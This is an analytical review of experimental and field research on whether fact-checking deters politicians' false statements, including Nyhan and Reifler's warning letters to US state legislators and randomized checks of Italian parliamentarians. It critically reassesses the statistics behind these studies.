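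Advisors expected about 82 percent of investors to invest after hearing that conditions were good, and about 36 percent after "I do not know". On those estimates, the lie was worth about 9.6 units after the fine and feigned ignorance about 9.1, so an advisor who cared only about earnings would have kept lying. The researchers suggest that advisors switched because feigning ignorance feels less dishonest. They asked 160 students in a lecture how they saw the two messages. Of the 147 who considered the messages to be lies, 68 percent rated the direct lie as worse and 15 percent rated it as milder.

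The substitution weakened somewhat with experience. Over the last five rounds, advisors told the truth 25.0 percent of the time with the fine and 18.3 percent without it, but a gap this small could be due to chance. Evasion under the fine fell from 30.6 percent in the first five rounds to 22.8 percent in the last five, perhaps because advisors noticed investors becoming wary of it.

Other experiments had similar results. Khalmetski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz, in which senders could pay to stay silent and receivers could pay to punish a lie. When punishment was possible, senders did not tell the truth more often on average, but they stayed silent somewhat more often. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) find that senders would rather evade than lie directly, especially if they can tell part of the truth.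 Alempaki and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance both to deceive and to look deceptive.

### How listeners read vagueness and silence

Evasion works only if listeners don't assume the worst. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument they do, but real listeners vary widely in how suspicious they are.

In the Tilburg experiment, followers were hardly suspicious of vague messages. Leaders usually announced a high value exactly, so a vague message meant the value was probably not high. When a leader contributed and said "middle or high", followers would have done better on average not to contribute. But 71 percent of them contributed, compared with 87 percent after an exact claim of "high", and the difference was not statistically significant. Each version of the game had only four separate groups of players, so a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

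These followers may have been ignoring messages in general. When leaders could be vague, 74 percent of them contributed even if a leader who had contributed admitted that the value was middle. When leaders had to be exact, only about a third did. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that giving leaders more messages to choose from led followers to watch what the leader did and pay less attention to what the leader said.

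To measure the discount more precisely, *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) made false statements impossible. The 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds. Each sender had a score from 0 to 5, which the receiver had to guess. Each player could win eight euros instead of one. A higher guess improved the sender's chance of winning, and a more accurate guess improved the receiver's.

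Half of the participants played a version in which senders could report any range that contained their score. Most senders with a 2, for instance, said "between 2 and 5", which is true but makes the score sound higher. In the other version, senders had to give the exact score or say nothing. Senders disclosed something 75 percent of the time when they could use ranges, but only 51.5 percent when they had to be exact. The exact rule led senders with low scores to keep quiet. Almost nobody with a 0 or 1 revealed it under that rule, while more than 80 percent of those with a 3 or higher did.

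A receiver who took a range at face value would guess its midpoint. When senders could be vague, the true score was on average only 13 percent of the way up the possible range. Receivers guessed 25 percent, making about two-thirds of the necessary correction from the midpoint. When senders stayed silent under the exact rule, their scores averaged 25 percent of the way up the scale and receivers guessed 33 percent, again making about two-thirds of the necessary correction.

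Those averages combine two kinds of receivers. Many saw through the vagueness almost completely, while others guessed the exact midpoint. Deversi and colleagues classify 43 percent as naive, though they count anyone who guessed the midpoint in at least 15 percent of the rounds without an exact score. The naive receivers made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the roughly 30 percent of rounds in which senders had departed from the predicted strategy. They chose to exclude those rounds after seeing the results, so the overall benefit of precision is less certain than the benefit to naive receivers.

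Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied silence in a similar game, in which senders could reveal the truth or withhold it but could not lie. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and on average senders were right about how receivers would react. In Munich, too, receivers became more sceptical as they saw the true score after each round, and senders adjusted. Voters get much less feedback, because they may never find out what a politician left out of a speech.

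Listeners can also be too suspicious. In the Cologne experiment, more than 70 percent of investors invested after "I do not know" when advisors could not falsely claim ignorance. When advisors could, only 50.6 percent invested, and the fine reduced this to 38.7 percent. But most advisors who said they didn't know were telling the truth. Even with the fine, conditions were good about 42 percent of the time after this message, and investing was profitable on average whenever the chance was above 33 percent. Some investors may have disliked the risk. Still, investors earned less when evasion was possible, and advisors who truly didn't know had more trouble being believed.

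### Changing the chance of a check

In the Cologne experiment, a lie that worked was always fined, so the result is little evidence of how people behave when few claims are checked. A game with the same structure as Min and Ederer's model is closer to that situation. A ball was red or blue, and the sender chose how often to misreport each colour. The computer flagged false messages with a set probability, and receivers knew the sender's strategy and whether the message was flagged. Receivers earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and senders earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

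The model predicts more lying as flags become more likely, but in the experiment lying did not meaningfully rise or fall. The only penalty for being flagged was losing the receiver's trust in that one message, so flags gave senders little reason not to lie. The result is evidence against the worry that better detection prompts more lies, at least among people playing for a few dollars.

Fact-checks may reduce lying more when they identify the liar. *Web of lies*, by Makovi and Muñoz Herrera, reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 participants passed information through a network. Everyone in the network gained from a lie, although the researchers had told participants to be truthful. Verification reduced the spread of lies only moderately, and the effect depended on exposing who had lied as well as what was false. A Community Note exposes the person who posted the claim, but an article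 debunking a rumour may not name anyone who spread it.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had senders describe two facts, only one of which could be verified. The receiver chose which one in one version of the experiment, and the sender chose in another. Receivers did better when one fact could be verified than when neither could. This benefit comes from what receivers learn and doesn't require senders to become more honest about the other fact.

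### From students to politicians

The Cologne experiment is good evidence that a penalty for false statements can cause substitution, because the researchers assigned the fine and knew what every advisor knew. It is much weaker evidence about how often politicians would respond this way. A successful lie earned an advisor an extra 25 euro cents, and the fine was about 8 cents. With so little at stake, a mild dislike of lying can decide what someone does. A candidate who thinks a false claim could win an election has far more to gain, and possibly far more to lose.

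Professional speakers may also differ from students in how they feel about lying. Khalmetski and colleagues cite a study by Alain Cohn and others in which bank employees lied more after being reminded of their profession. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues later repeated the test with bankers in other parts of the world and did not find the effect, so we should not assume that professionals are generally less honest.

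Advisors in Cologne had only one way to evade, and it made investors much less likely to invest. A politician can change the subject, quote someone else, or choose a true figure from a better year, and supporters may like a vague claim just as much as a precise one. This suggests that the experiments understate how readily speakers replace false claims with evasion. In another respect they may overstate it, because no one in these games could ask the sender a second question. An interviewer can press a politician for a number, and an opponent can point out that the politician avoided the question.

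Anonymity removes another large part of the penalty. Participants did not know whom they were playing with and changed partners between rounds, so a student caught lying in one round carried no reputation for it into the next. But a False rating stays online under a politician's name, and rivals can use it in advertisements years later. The researchers also told participants exactly how the fine worked, while a state legislator has to guess whether anyone will check a claim and whether voters will care, and may not have thought about fact-checkers at all.

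## Warning letters to US state legislators

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), political scientists Nyhan and Reifler tested whether state legislators would attract less criticism for inaccurate claims if they were repeatedly reminded that a fact-checker was watching. They ran the test in the last months of the 2012 election campaign and describe it as the first field experiment on how fact-checking affects elected officials.

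Nyhan and Reifler could not randomly assign fact-checkers to states, so they randomly chose which legislators received a letter. They had several reasons to expect state legislators to respond. These politicians get little press coverage, so a single bad rating makes up a large part of it. They have less money than members of Congress to counter a bad rating with advertising. Many also have few or no staff, so they may open their own mail, whereas aides handle most of the mail in congressional offices.

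### What the legislators received

Nyhan and Reifler ran their experiment in nine of the eleven states where PolitiFact had an affiliate: Florida, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. They left out Georgia and New Hampshire, where they worked. They first grouped the 1,169 legislators into small sets that were alike in state, party, chamber, past vote share, fundraising and whether PolitiFact had rated them before. Within each set, they randomly assigned legislators to receive a threat letter (392 in total), a placebo letter (386) or no letter (391).

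The researchers mailed the letters on 23 August, 18 September and 12 October, each time to both the legislator's capitol and district addresses. In the threat letter, they told legislators that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state and that the researchers were studying how elected officials reacted to it. "Politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk," they wrote, but only when someone exposes the lies. They said they wanted to know whether False and Pants on Fire verdicts damage a candidate's support, whether opponents use the verdicts in attack advertisements, and whether legislators would lose their seats over them.

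The letter came with two Pants on Fire articles from PolitiFact Georgia, balanced by party, as examples of the coverage a false claim might bring. The researchers also promised two more letters, to keep the legislator thinking about the subject during the campaign.

In the much shorter placebo letter, the researchers said only that they were studying the accuracy of political statements by legislators in the state, without mentioning fact-checkers, ratings or careers. They included it to account for the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. If legislators became more careful merely because two professors were watching, the placebo letter should have had much the same effect as the warning letter.

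Both letters included a postage-paid card for the legislator to sign and return. In the placebo group, 34 percent returned it, compared with 21 percent in the threat group. Nyhan and Reifler suspect that the threat letter annoyed people. Two legislators complained to an ethics review board, and the researchers stopped writing to them.

### Five legislators against twenty-two

Nyhan and Reifler counted two kinds of public criticism made between 24 August and election day, 6 November: ratings of Half True or worse from the state's PolitiFact affiliate, and articles or blog posts in the LexisNexis news database that questioned a specific claim by a legislator. To find the articles and posts, a research assistant who did not know which legislators had received which letter searched for each name within 50 words of terms such as "falsehood", "whopper" and "hornswoggle", and read the results.

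Both kinds of criticism were rare. PolitiFact rated 26 of the 1,169 legislators, 18 of them negatively, and the press search found nine others. The table compares the threat group with the other two groups combined.

| Outcome | Threat letter (392) | Placebo or no letter (777) | Reduction | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 44% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
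| Claim questioned in the press | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 75% | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 55% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the letter had no effect. Nyhan and Reifler used one-sided tests, which count only gaps in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which here doubles the p-value. At the usual 0.05 threshold, two of the three results are significant in one-sided tests, and none is in two-sided tests.

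A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have a firm prediction and would treat an effect in the opposite direction as noise. It is harder to defend here because the letters might have irritated legislators and made them less careful, and a resulting rise in criticism would have been worth reporting. Two-sided tests are also the norm in this kind of research.

The p-values in the table come from linear regressions, which can be unreliable when so few people experience the outcome. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts and suits small numbers better, gives a one-sided p-value just under 0.07 for the combined outcome and a two-sided one of about 0.10. A logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.052. All of these results weakly suggest an effect, but chance remains a reasonable explanation.

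### How much a single case matters

If one more legislator in the threat group had drawn criticism, the combined count would have been 6 against 22. Fisher's one-sided p-value would have risen to about 0.12, and the regression's p-value would have risen from 0.028 to about 0.065. The press result is even more fragile because it depends on a count of 1 against 8. A second critical article about someone in the threat group would have raised its one-sided p-value from 0.042 to about 0.15.

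Such counts can easily change, as an earlier version of the results shows. In *The Effects of Fact-Checking Threat*, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) counted 3 negative PolitiFact ratings in the threat group and 13 elsewhere, and reported that the letter had reduced criticism by 63 percent. By 2014, each count had risen by one. The reported reduction fell to 55 percent, and Fisher's test was no longer significant, even one-sided.

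The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. If the letter halved the rate of criticism, from 2.8 to 1.4 percent, an experiment of this size would give a significant two-sided result only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting that effect 80 percent of the time would require about 1,650 legislators in each of two groups. If the letter cut criticism by only a quarter, each group would need about 7,600, which is more than all the state legislators in the country.

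The effects found in small experiments also tend to be exaggerated. With 22 cases in the comparison groups, the regression could reach one-sided significance only if the threat group had 5 cases or fewer, so the smallest significant reduction possible was 55 percent. If the letter had reduced criticism by 20 or 30 percent, Nyhan and Reifler would have found either nothing significant or an effect about twice as large as the real one.

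A 55 percent reduction also requires many legislators to have read the letter. Nyhan and Reifler point out that if only a quarter of the threat group read it, its effect on those readers must have been four times the average. That would be a drop of more than 6 percentage points, but only 2.8 percent of the other legislators drew any criticism. Unless the readers were unusually prone to criticism, at least 55 percent of the group must have taken in the message, even if it worked on every one of them. That is possible, since many people read a letter without returning the card, but a smaller effect seems more likely.

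The two comparison groups also differed. The rates in the paper's supplement imply that about 14 legislators (3.6 percent) drew criticism in the placebo group and 8 (2.0 percent) in the group that heard nothing. Nyhan and Reifler attribute this to chance and combine the groups. That is sensible, because the gap is not statistically significant and a bland note about a study of accuracy is unlikely to make anyone less accurate. But the 1.6-point gap is exactly as large as the effect they attribute to the threat letter.

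The threat letter looks more effective when compared with the placebo group alone (one-sided p = 0.016) than in the combined comparison. The count was 5 among legislators sent the threat letter and 8 among those sent no letter, and 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

### Criticism and accuracy

Nyhan and Reifler counted public criticism of legislators' accuracy rather than false statements themselves. They considered it infeasible to assess every statement by more than a thousand legislators, and nobody records most of those statements. Readers have often taken the study to show that the letters made politicians more honest, as in Good Authority's *When Threatened with Fact Checking, Politicians Really Will Lie Less Often*.

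A false claim leads to criticism only if somebody notices it and publicly challenges it. Suppose that 1,000 legislators make five false claims each and that journalists challenge one in 200, for a total of 25 challenges. If the legislators drop half of their false claims after receiving a warning letter, the number of challenges falls to about 12. It also falls to about 12 if they make just as many false claims but move half of them from press releases to private dinners that no journalist attends.

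A legislator could also avoid a bad rating by preparing better. PolitiFact expects speakers to prove what they say, so a legislator who has just received two sample fact-checks might start keeping sources ready for doubtful statistics.

Because legislators were assigned to the three groups at random, the groups should have been equally interesting to journalists beforehand. The PolitiFact affiliates also did not know who had received letters, although PolitiFact Texas saw one copy in October. After that, it published only two fact-checks of legislators in the experiment, and the only negative one concerned a legislator who had not received the threat letter. So if the fall in criticism was not just due to chance, it probably came from something the legislators did.

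PolitiFact's ratings come closer to measuring falsehood than the press measure does. A PolitiFact rating required research, but an article counted toward the press measure if the writer or someone quoted in it simply disputed a specific claim. Six of the nine articles were opinion pieces or blog posts. Only the press measure showed a statistically significant effect by itself, and the effect on PolitiFact's ratings could easily be chance.

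Many legislators also had almost no prospect of being rated. In the 2013 count, PolitiFact's affiliates in Florida, Ohio and Virginia had not rated any state legislators during the study period, apparently because they were busy with the presidential race. Those three states supplied 421 of the 1,169 legislators. The PolitiFact measure would probably have been zero for these legislators no matter how often they lied.

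### Did legislators go quiet or become vague?

Legislators who were sent the letter could also have avoided criticism by talking less to the press. To check for this, Nyhan and Reifler compared the groups on three rough measures of how much legislators said, and found no significant difference on any of them.

The most informative of the three is the number of news articles that mentioned each legislator without the accuracy-related search terms. Legislators in the comparison groups averaged 9.3 such articles, and those in the threat group averaged about 1.8 more. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the letter is unlikely to have reduced this coverage by more than about 6 percent, so a general drop in public activity can't explain a 55 percent fall in criticism.

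The number of pages on legislators' websites is weaker evidence. The researchers could get this number for only 789 legislators, and they counted every page online a week after the election, including any posted before the first letter. The margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of more than a quarter in the number of pages.

The third measure was whether PolitiFact had given the legislator any rating, good or bad. The rates imply that it rated about 8 legislators in the threat group and 18 in the others, which is nearly the same proportion of each. Half of the 8 received a negative rating, compared with 14 of the 18. One would expect this pattern if legislators kept making checkable claims and got more of them right. But with so few ratings, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six.

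None of these measures can detect vagueness, because a legislator who replaced figures with slogans could appear in just as many articles and have just as many web pages. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge in a footnote that legislators may have responded by making fewer specific factual claims, a possibility a reviewer had suggested. They left it for future work because testing it would mean classifying politicians' statements, as Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) later did for Italy in *Fact-Checking Politicians*.

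In the Cologne experiment, students who faced a fine for false statements mostly switched to feigning ignorance rather than telling the truth. If legislators did something similar, Nyhan and Reifler would still have found less criticism, about the same amount of coverage, and no sign of silence. The paper concludes that the letter "did not suppress speech, but changed it", which would be true whether legislators switched to slogans or to correct figures.

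### One letter with several messages

Another objection, from Mattozzi and colleagues, is that the result is hard to attribute to fact-checking alone because the threat letter contained several messages, any of which might have influenced legislators. Legislators learned or were reminded that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state, learned that researchers were studying their reaction to it, read that lying can end careers, and were prompted to imagine an opponent's attack advertisement.

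The placebo letter deals with only part of this problem. It shows how legislators behave when they know that someone is studying the accuracy of their statements, but they might react more strongly to professors who plan to track which of them lose their seats. A warning about attack advertisements that didn't mention PolitiFact might also have made them cautious.

Nyhan and Reifler recognise that the letter might have deterred legislators by making exposure seem more likely or more damaging, or it might have reminded them that they ought to tell the truth. They say that it could plausibly have done both and that their design cannot separate the two. If the reminder alone produced the effect, sending letters about honesty would be cheaper than funding a newsroom to check claims.

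Sending different letters to more groups could have separated the effects of these messages. One group might have received only the news that PolitiFact had an affiliate in the state, another only the warning about careers, and a third an appeal to honesty with no mention of exposure. But the experiment had only 27 criticised legislators, so adding groups would have left very few to compare in each.

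### A second test, on Twitter

*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023) describes a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different treatment and outcome. The treatment resembled the warning letter but used a new partnership between local media outlets and fact-checking organisations. The outcome was the accuracy of legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial in early 2020. The researchers found limited evidence that the treatment affected accuracy, even among legislators in the media markets where the partnership operated.

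The limited evidence of an effect does not rule one out, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest improvement. Scoring posts does provide some data on every legislator who tweets. This avoids the worst problem of Nyhan and Reifler's 2012 study, which yielded information only when a journalist or an opponent chose to complain.

The two studies measured different outcomes, which could explain their different results even if both are correct. If legislators responded to a warning by speaking more vaguely, critics would have less to attack, and the first study would show an improvement. But the factual claims they still made might be no more accurate than before, in which case a study of accuracy would find little effect.

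The subject and the timing may matter too. In autumn 2012 the letters arrived within weeks of an election, when a legislator could picture a bad rating in an opponent's leaflet. The impeachment trial ended about nine months before the next general election. The trial was also a national, partisan dispute, so a legislator might repeat what the party's leaders were saying. A legislator who repeats a false claim shared by half the party may well believe it, and has less to fear from a fact-checker than one who invents a figure about local schools.

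By 2020, politicians had also had eight more years to get used to fact-checkers. They might have learned nothing new from a reminder, or they might have noticed that their own voters ignored the verdicts. The replication provides no way to choose between these explanations because the treatment, medium, subject and year all changed together.

The 2012 experiment could reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect was very large, so a careful replication would probably have found a smaller effect even if politics had not changed. Either a small true effect or none is consistent with both studies. A reduction of more than half in the number of false claims is the hardest to reconcile with the replication.

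### What a reminder adds to a real threat

All of the legislators, including those the researchers did not contact, lived in states where PolitiFact was already operating. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder, not the effect of opening a PolitiFact affiliate. They also note that fact-checkers do not normally send politicians reminders, and that more frequent fact-checks might make politicians less sensitive to them.

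The researchers argue that the result should apply outside the experiment, because the letter would probably not have worked if the danger had been imaginary. But people can respond to an exaggerated danger. About 2 percent of the legislators received any PolitiFact rating during the eleven weeks of the study, and fewer still received a bad one. A legislator who had just read two Pants on Fire articles, and been promised more letters, could easily have thought the risk was much higher. The researchers found no significant effect on negative ratings after the election, which they attribute to the threat becoming less noticeable and the letters wearing off.

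Drawing on the experiment, Nyhan wrote in *New at CJR* that fact-checkers create a "watchdog effect" and urged them to shift some of their attention from presidential candidates to lower-level politicians. That advice may be sound, but it goes beyond the evidence, because the letters changed only how much legislators thought about the risk of exposure, while more fact-checking would raise the risk itself.

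## Randomly selected fact-checks of Italian members of parliament

Nyhan and Reifler randomly chose who received a letter, but they did not control whom PolitiFact checked. In Italy, the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica let Mattozzi and colleagues randomise the fact-checks themselves. Pagella Politica has checked Italian politicians since 2012 and is almost the only organisation that checks those below the top rank. For ten weeks in 2021, it used a computer to choose at random which member of parliament to check next.

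The researchers also collected nearly everything these politicians said in public, including true statements and statements that nobody could check, so they could look for the substitution that Nyhan and Reifler could not detect. But their experiment mainly measures the effect of receiving a negative fact-check, because they compared politicians who received one with those who did not, and both groups faced the prospect of one.

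### One false statement a week

Mattozzi and colleagues wanted politicians who speak in public often but are not so prominent that Pagella Politica would have to check them anyway. According to the 2022 version of their paper, they started with the communications regulator's lists of the politicians who appear most on television news. They removed ministers, party leaders and holders of the highest offices, then the most exposed tenth and the least exposed tenth of the rest, and finally anyone without an active Twitter account. This left 55 members of parliament from six parties.

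The study ran for 16 weeks, from 22 March to 11 July 2021. During the first three weeks and the last three, the researchers only observed. In each of the ten weeks in between, they followed the same procedure:

1. The researchers gathered every statement by the 55 politicians that Italy's four main news agencies had reported the week before.
2. A machine-learning program picked out the verifiable statements, and Pagella Politica's staff reviewed its choices.
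3. The staff rated the verifiable statements on a five-point scale. The study counts Utterly False, Mostly False and Half False as incorrect, and Almost True and Completely True as correct.
4. A computer drew one politician from those who had made at least one incorrect statement, and then drew one of that politician's incorrect statements. No politician could come up twice.
5. Pagella Politica researched the statement in its usual way and published the verdict on a Monday morning.

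For example, Fabio Rampelli of the right-wing party Brothers of Italy said in April 2021 that the brand of the airline Alitalia was worth a billion euros. Pagella Politica rated this Mostly False, because estimates put the value at about 50 to 70 million. In slides from 2023, Mattozzi and colleagues contrast this with his statement a day earlier that most of the government's Covid measures had been ineffective for health and deadly for the economy, which they class as unverifiable.

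Pagella Politica told each fact-checked politician about the verdict by tagging them in two tweets. The researchers wanted the other politicians to know about the verdict too, because otherwise any difference between the groups might only show that the tweets had reminded the tagged politicians that fact-checkers exist. They paid for a video about each verdict to run until Friday evening on popular websites and social media in the two postcodes around parliament. In an average week the video appeared about 19,800 times, and viewers watched it to the end about 14,800 times. It is unknown how many of those viewers were members of parliament.

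The researchers trained the sorting program on 12,070 older statements that Pagella Politica had labelled by hand, and in testing it found only about 61 percent of the verifiable ones. The study counts the verifiable statements that the program missed as unverifiable. If the program misses the same share of everyone's claims, the comparison between groups is still fair. But it might miss more claims from a politician who stopped quoting figures and went on making factual claims.

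### The fall in false statements

The researchers estimated the effect by difference-in-differences. They compared each of the ten fact-checked politicians with those whom Pagella Politica did not check, or had not yet checked, and then combined the ten comparisons.

In the three weeks before the checks began, the ten politicians averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week each, or only 20 in total. After a negative fact-check, they made 0.378 fewer a week than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have, a fall of 56 percent. Given the usual margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.67, so the check may have helped only slightly or removed almost all false statements.

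The improvement lasted as long as eight weeks. There is less evidence about the later weeks because only the five politicians whom Pagella Politica checked first were observed for that long.

The number of correct statements per week barely changed, falling by 0.04 from 1.07. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that fact-checking "neither increases nor displaces correct statements", but the estimate is too imprecise to support that. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 0.5, which includes the rise that would have occurred if politicians had replaced every false statement they stopped making with a correct one.

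### Did the politicians become vaguer?

The politicians' total number of statements also fell by about 6.5 a week, from 52, although a fall this large could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). Few of their statements were verifiable to begin with, so nearly all of the fall must have been in unverifiable ones.

The table gives a rough calculation of what happened to each kind of statement. It also covers an autumn 2020 pilot study, in which the researchers followed 69 politicians and ran checks for five weeks. The figures for unverifiable statements, and for correct statements in the pilot, come from subtracting one published average or estimate from another.

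| Statements per politician per week | Main study, before | Change | Pilot, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2 | −6.5 | 25.2 | −5.9 |
| Unverifiable | 50.4 | −6.1 | 23.3 | −5.1 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | 0.47 | −0.40 |
| Unverifiable share of all statements | 96.7% | to 97.1% | 92.6% | to 94.4% |

In the main study, politicians made about six fewer unverifiable statements a week, and the unverifiable share of their statements rose by less than half a percentage point. Judging by these averages, they responded more by saying less than by being vaguer.

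The share of unverifiable statements can rise even if no politician becomes vaguer. Suppose a politician makes 50 unverifiable statements, one true statement and one false statement. If the politician drops the false statement without replacing it, the unverifiable share rises from 96 to 98 percent.

Some politicians may still have replaced false claims with vague ones. Even if all of them had done so every time, they would have made only about 0.4 more unverifiable statements a week. The total number of such statements varies far too much for an increase that small to be visible.

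According to Mattozzi and colleagues, an online appendix shows the same pattern in the weekly proportions of incorrect, correct and unverifiable statements. Weekly proportions can move much more than the overall share, because a quiet week counts as much as a busy one. If a politician makes five statements in a week and only one is verifiable, dropping that one raises the unverifiable proportion from 80 to 100 percent. This proportion can therefore rise simply because a politician drops a false claim without replacing it.

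The pilot gives somewhat better evidence that politicians avoided claims that can be checked. Verifiable statements fell by 0.80 from 1.87 a week, a statistically significant drop and twice the fall in incorrect statements. The politicians therefore seem to have dropped about as many true claims as false ones, which would be worse for the public than the main study suggests. But only five politicians received a check in the pilot, and the fall in verifiable statements in the main study was not statistically significant.

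Mattozzi and colleagues say the politicians responded with greater "ambiguity", by which they mean only that a smaller proportion of the politicians' statements could be checked. They sorted statements into verifiable and unverifiable, but did not measure how vague each politician's language was, which they leave to future work. One statement they class as unverifiable is the straightforward argument that exempting companies from social contributions for new workers could help them grow and ease unemployment. A politician who makes more arguments like this and quotes fewer false figures gives voters less to check, but isn't necessarily hiding anything.

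The researchers have changed how they describe this finding. In a May 2022 seminar abstract, also called *Fact-checking Politicians*, Nocito, Mattozzi and Sobbrio (2022) reported a fall in the number of verifiable statements. In the paper they published that November, this fall was not statistically significant. Mattozzi and colleagues instead emphasised that the probability of a politician making any verifiable statement in a given week had fallen by 15 percentage points from 63 percent, with a p-value of about 0.09. They concluded that politicians "deliberately" increased their ambiguity. In the 2026 version, which calculates the margin of error more cautiously, the p-value is about 0.11.

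In a later abstract for the 2022 paper, Mattozzi and colleagues wrote that politicians tend to replace incorrect statements with unverifiable ones or with silence. The 2026 abstract repeats this but says only that politicians "may" be making their language more ambiguous. The main estimate of 0.378 fewer incorrect statements has not changed.

### Ten politicians after a bad week

Before the fact-checks, the ten politicians who would receive one averaged 0.60 incorrect statements, against 0.07 for the other 45. Mattozzi and colleagues treat the groups as broadly balanced on this measure because the gap is not statistically significant, but with only ten people in one group, even a gap this large can fail to reach significance. Nine of the ten also belonged to populist parties, compared with 56 percent of the others.

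These differences arose because only politicians who had said something false the week before entered the computer's random draw. The researchers called their study a randomised field experiment in 2022, but in 2026 they called it a difference-in-differences analysis "complemented by" a randomised intervention. The newer description is more accurate, because the headline estimate compares the politicians who were drawn with all the others, including those who were not in the draw.

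Some of the measured improvement may be regression to the mean. A politician who has just had an unusually bad week will probably do better afterwards, with or without a fact-check. Each of the ten fact-checked politicians had made at least one false statement in the week before their check, while most of the comparison group had not.

To deal with this, the researchers also compared each politician only with others in the same draw, who had said something false in the same week. This lowers the estimated reduction from 0.378 to 0.268, which is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p is about 0.03) and narrowly misses significance in another (about 0.06). I would give this estimate more weight than the main estimate because it relies on the random draw. But the number of observations implies that a typical draw contained only about three politicians, and the draw in the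 tenth week contained just one, so the selection that week was not random.

The researchers then ran a randomisation test, in which they pretended that the computer had drawn other politicians from the same pools and estimated the "effect" on them for 1,100 combinations. These politicians also made fewer false statements afterwards, as regression to the mean would predict, but on average they improved less than half as much as the politicians who had really received a fact-check. None of the 1,100 estimated effects was as large as the real one.

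That suggests regression to the mean explains only part of the fall. But the test is less strict than it appears, because the researchers left out the politician the computer had actually drawn each week. A standard test would also include combinations that mix real and substitute politicians. If the computer had happened to draw the politicians with the worst records, they would have had more room to improve than any of the substitutes, and the real result could have beaten all 1,100 others even if fact-checking had no effect.

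How the computer made the draw therefore matters. Mattozzi and colleagues say in their papers that they drew a politician first, so that those who make many false statements would not be more likely to be picked. But in the trial's public registration, they describe drawing a false statement and then taking whoever had made it, which would make those politicians more likely to be picked. They registered the trial in January 2022, six months after it ended, although they say they submitted their analysis plan before it began.

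Another weakness is that Pagella Politica's staff both published the checks and rated the later statements, so they knew which politicians they had already checked. A fact-checker who has just criticised a politician might judge that politician's next claims more harshly, or might look at them less closely because the politician cannot be selected again.

The researchers' strongest reply to the small sample is that two other samples gave similar results. In the pilot, incorrect statements fell by 0.40 from 0.47 a week, and they also fell in an observational sample, where Pagella Politica chose its own targets. The three samples together cover 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative fact-check, and 448 incorrect statements. The similar results make a fluke less likely. They do less to rule out regression to the mean, because the pilot used much the same design and fact-checkers who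 choose their own targets also tend to pick people who have just said something false.

The economist Sergei Guriev discussed the work of Mattozzi and colleagues at a Paris conference in July 2023. He called it "very convincing" but thought the standard errors in the analysis of how long the effect lasts were too small. An estimate in the 2026 version raises a similar doubt, because it puts the reduction at 0.430 with a standard error of 0.016, which is implausibly precise for an effect on ten people.

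### Why one fact-check might change what a politician says

Pagella Politica could check any of the 55 politicians before or after the study, so it is not obvious why receiving one check should make a politician more careful than colleagues who face the same risk.

The politicians may have made honest mistakes and taken more care once they learned of them. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt this, partly because more careful politicians should have made more correct statements. They also found that politicians who had received another negative fact-check in the past year, and so should already have been taking more care, responded at least as strongly as the rest. But this finding compares only two politicians with eight others.

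A politician who learns that a figure is wrong may also stop using it. In slides from 2023, Mattozzi and colleagues quote an estimate by Michael Dobbs, founder of The Washington Post's Fact Checker, that candidates stopped repeating a falsehood in perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the cases he checked. The published Italian results do not separate repeated claims from new ones, so part of the improvement could come from politicians dropping one discredited claim without becoming more careful about anything else.

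Politicians might instead come to expect more checks. The researchers find this implausible because Pagella Politica seldom returns to the same mid-rank politician. Only 31 of the 55 had received a negative fact-check before, and only 11 had received more than one, a median of 98 days apart. But politicians may not know these figures, and someone who has just had a bad experience can easily overestimate the chance of another.

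Mattozzi and colleagues prefer the explanation that each negative fact-check harms a politician more than the last. Suppose the first does 10 units of harm, the second does 30, and a false claim always has a 5 percent chance of exposure. The expected penalty for a false claim then rises from 0.5 to 1.5 after the first fact-check. The harm might grow because voters lose patience, party leaders pass the politician over for senior posts, or politicians dislike thinking of themselves as liars.

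There is little evidence that being fact-checked again does a politician more harm than the first time. Part of it comes from two politicians with a recent negative fact-check, who also made more false statements beforehand and so had more room to improve. In a broader comparison in 2022, Mattozzi and colleagues found that politicians whom Pagella Politica had checked before cut their false statements by 0.47 a week, while those it had never checked cut theirs by 0.13. But the first group started from 0.86 a week and the second from 0.22, so the second group improved at least as much in proportion.

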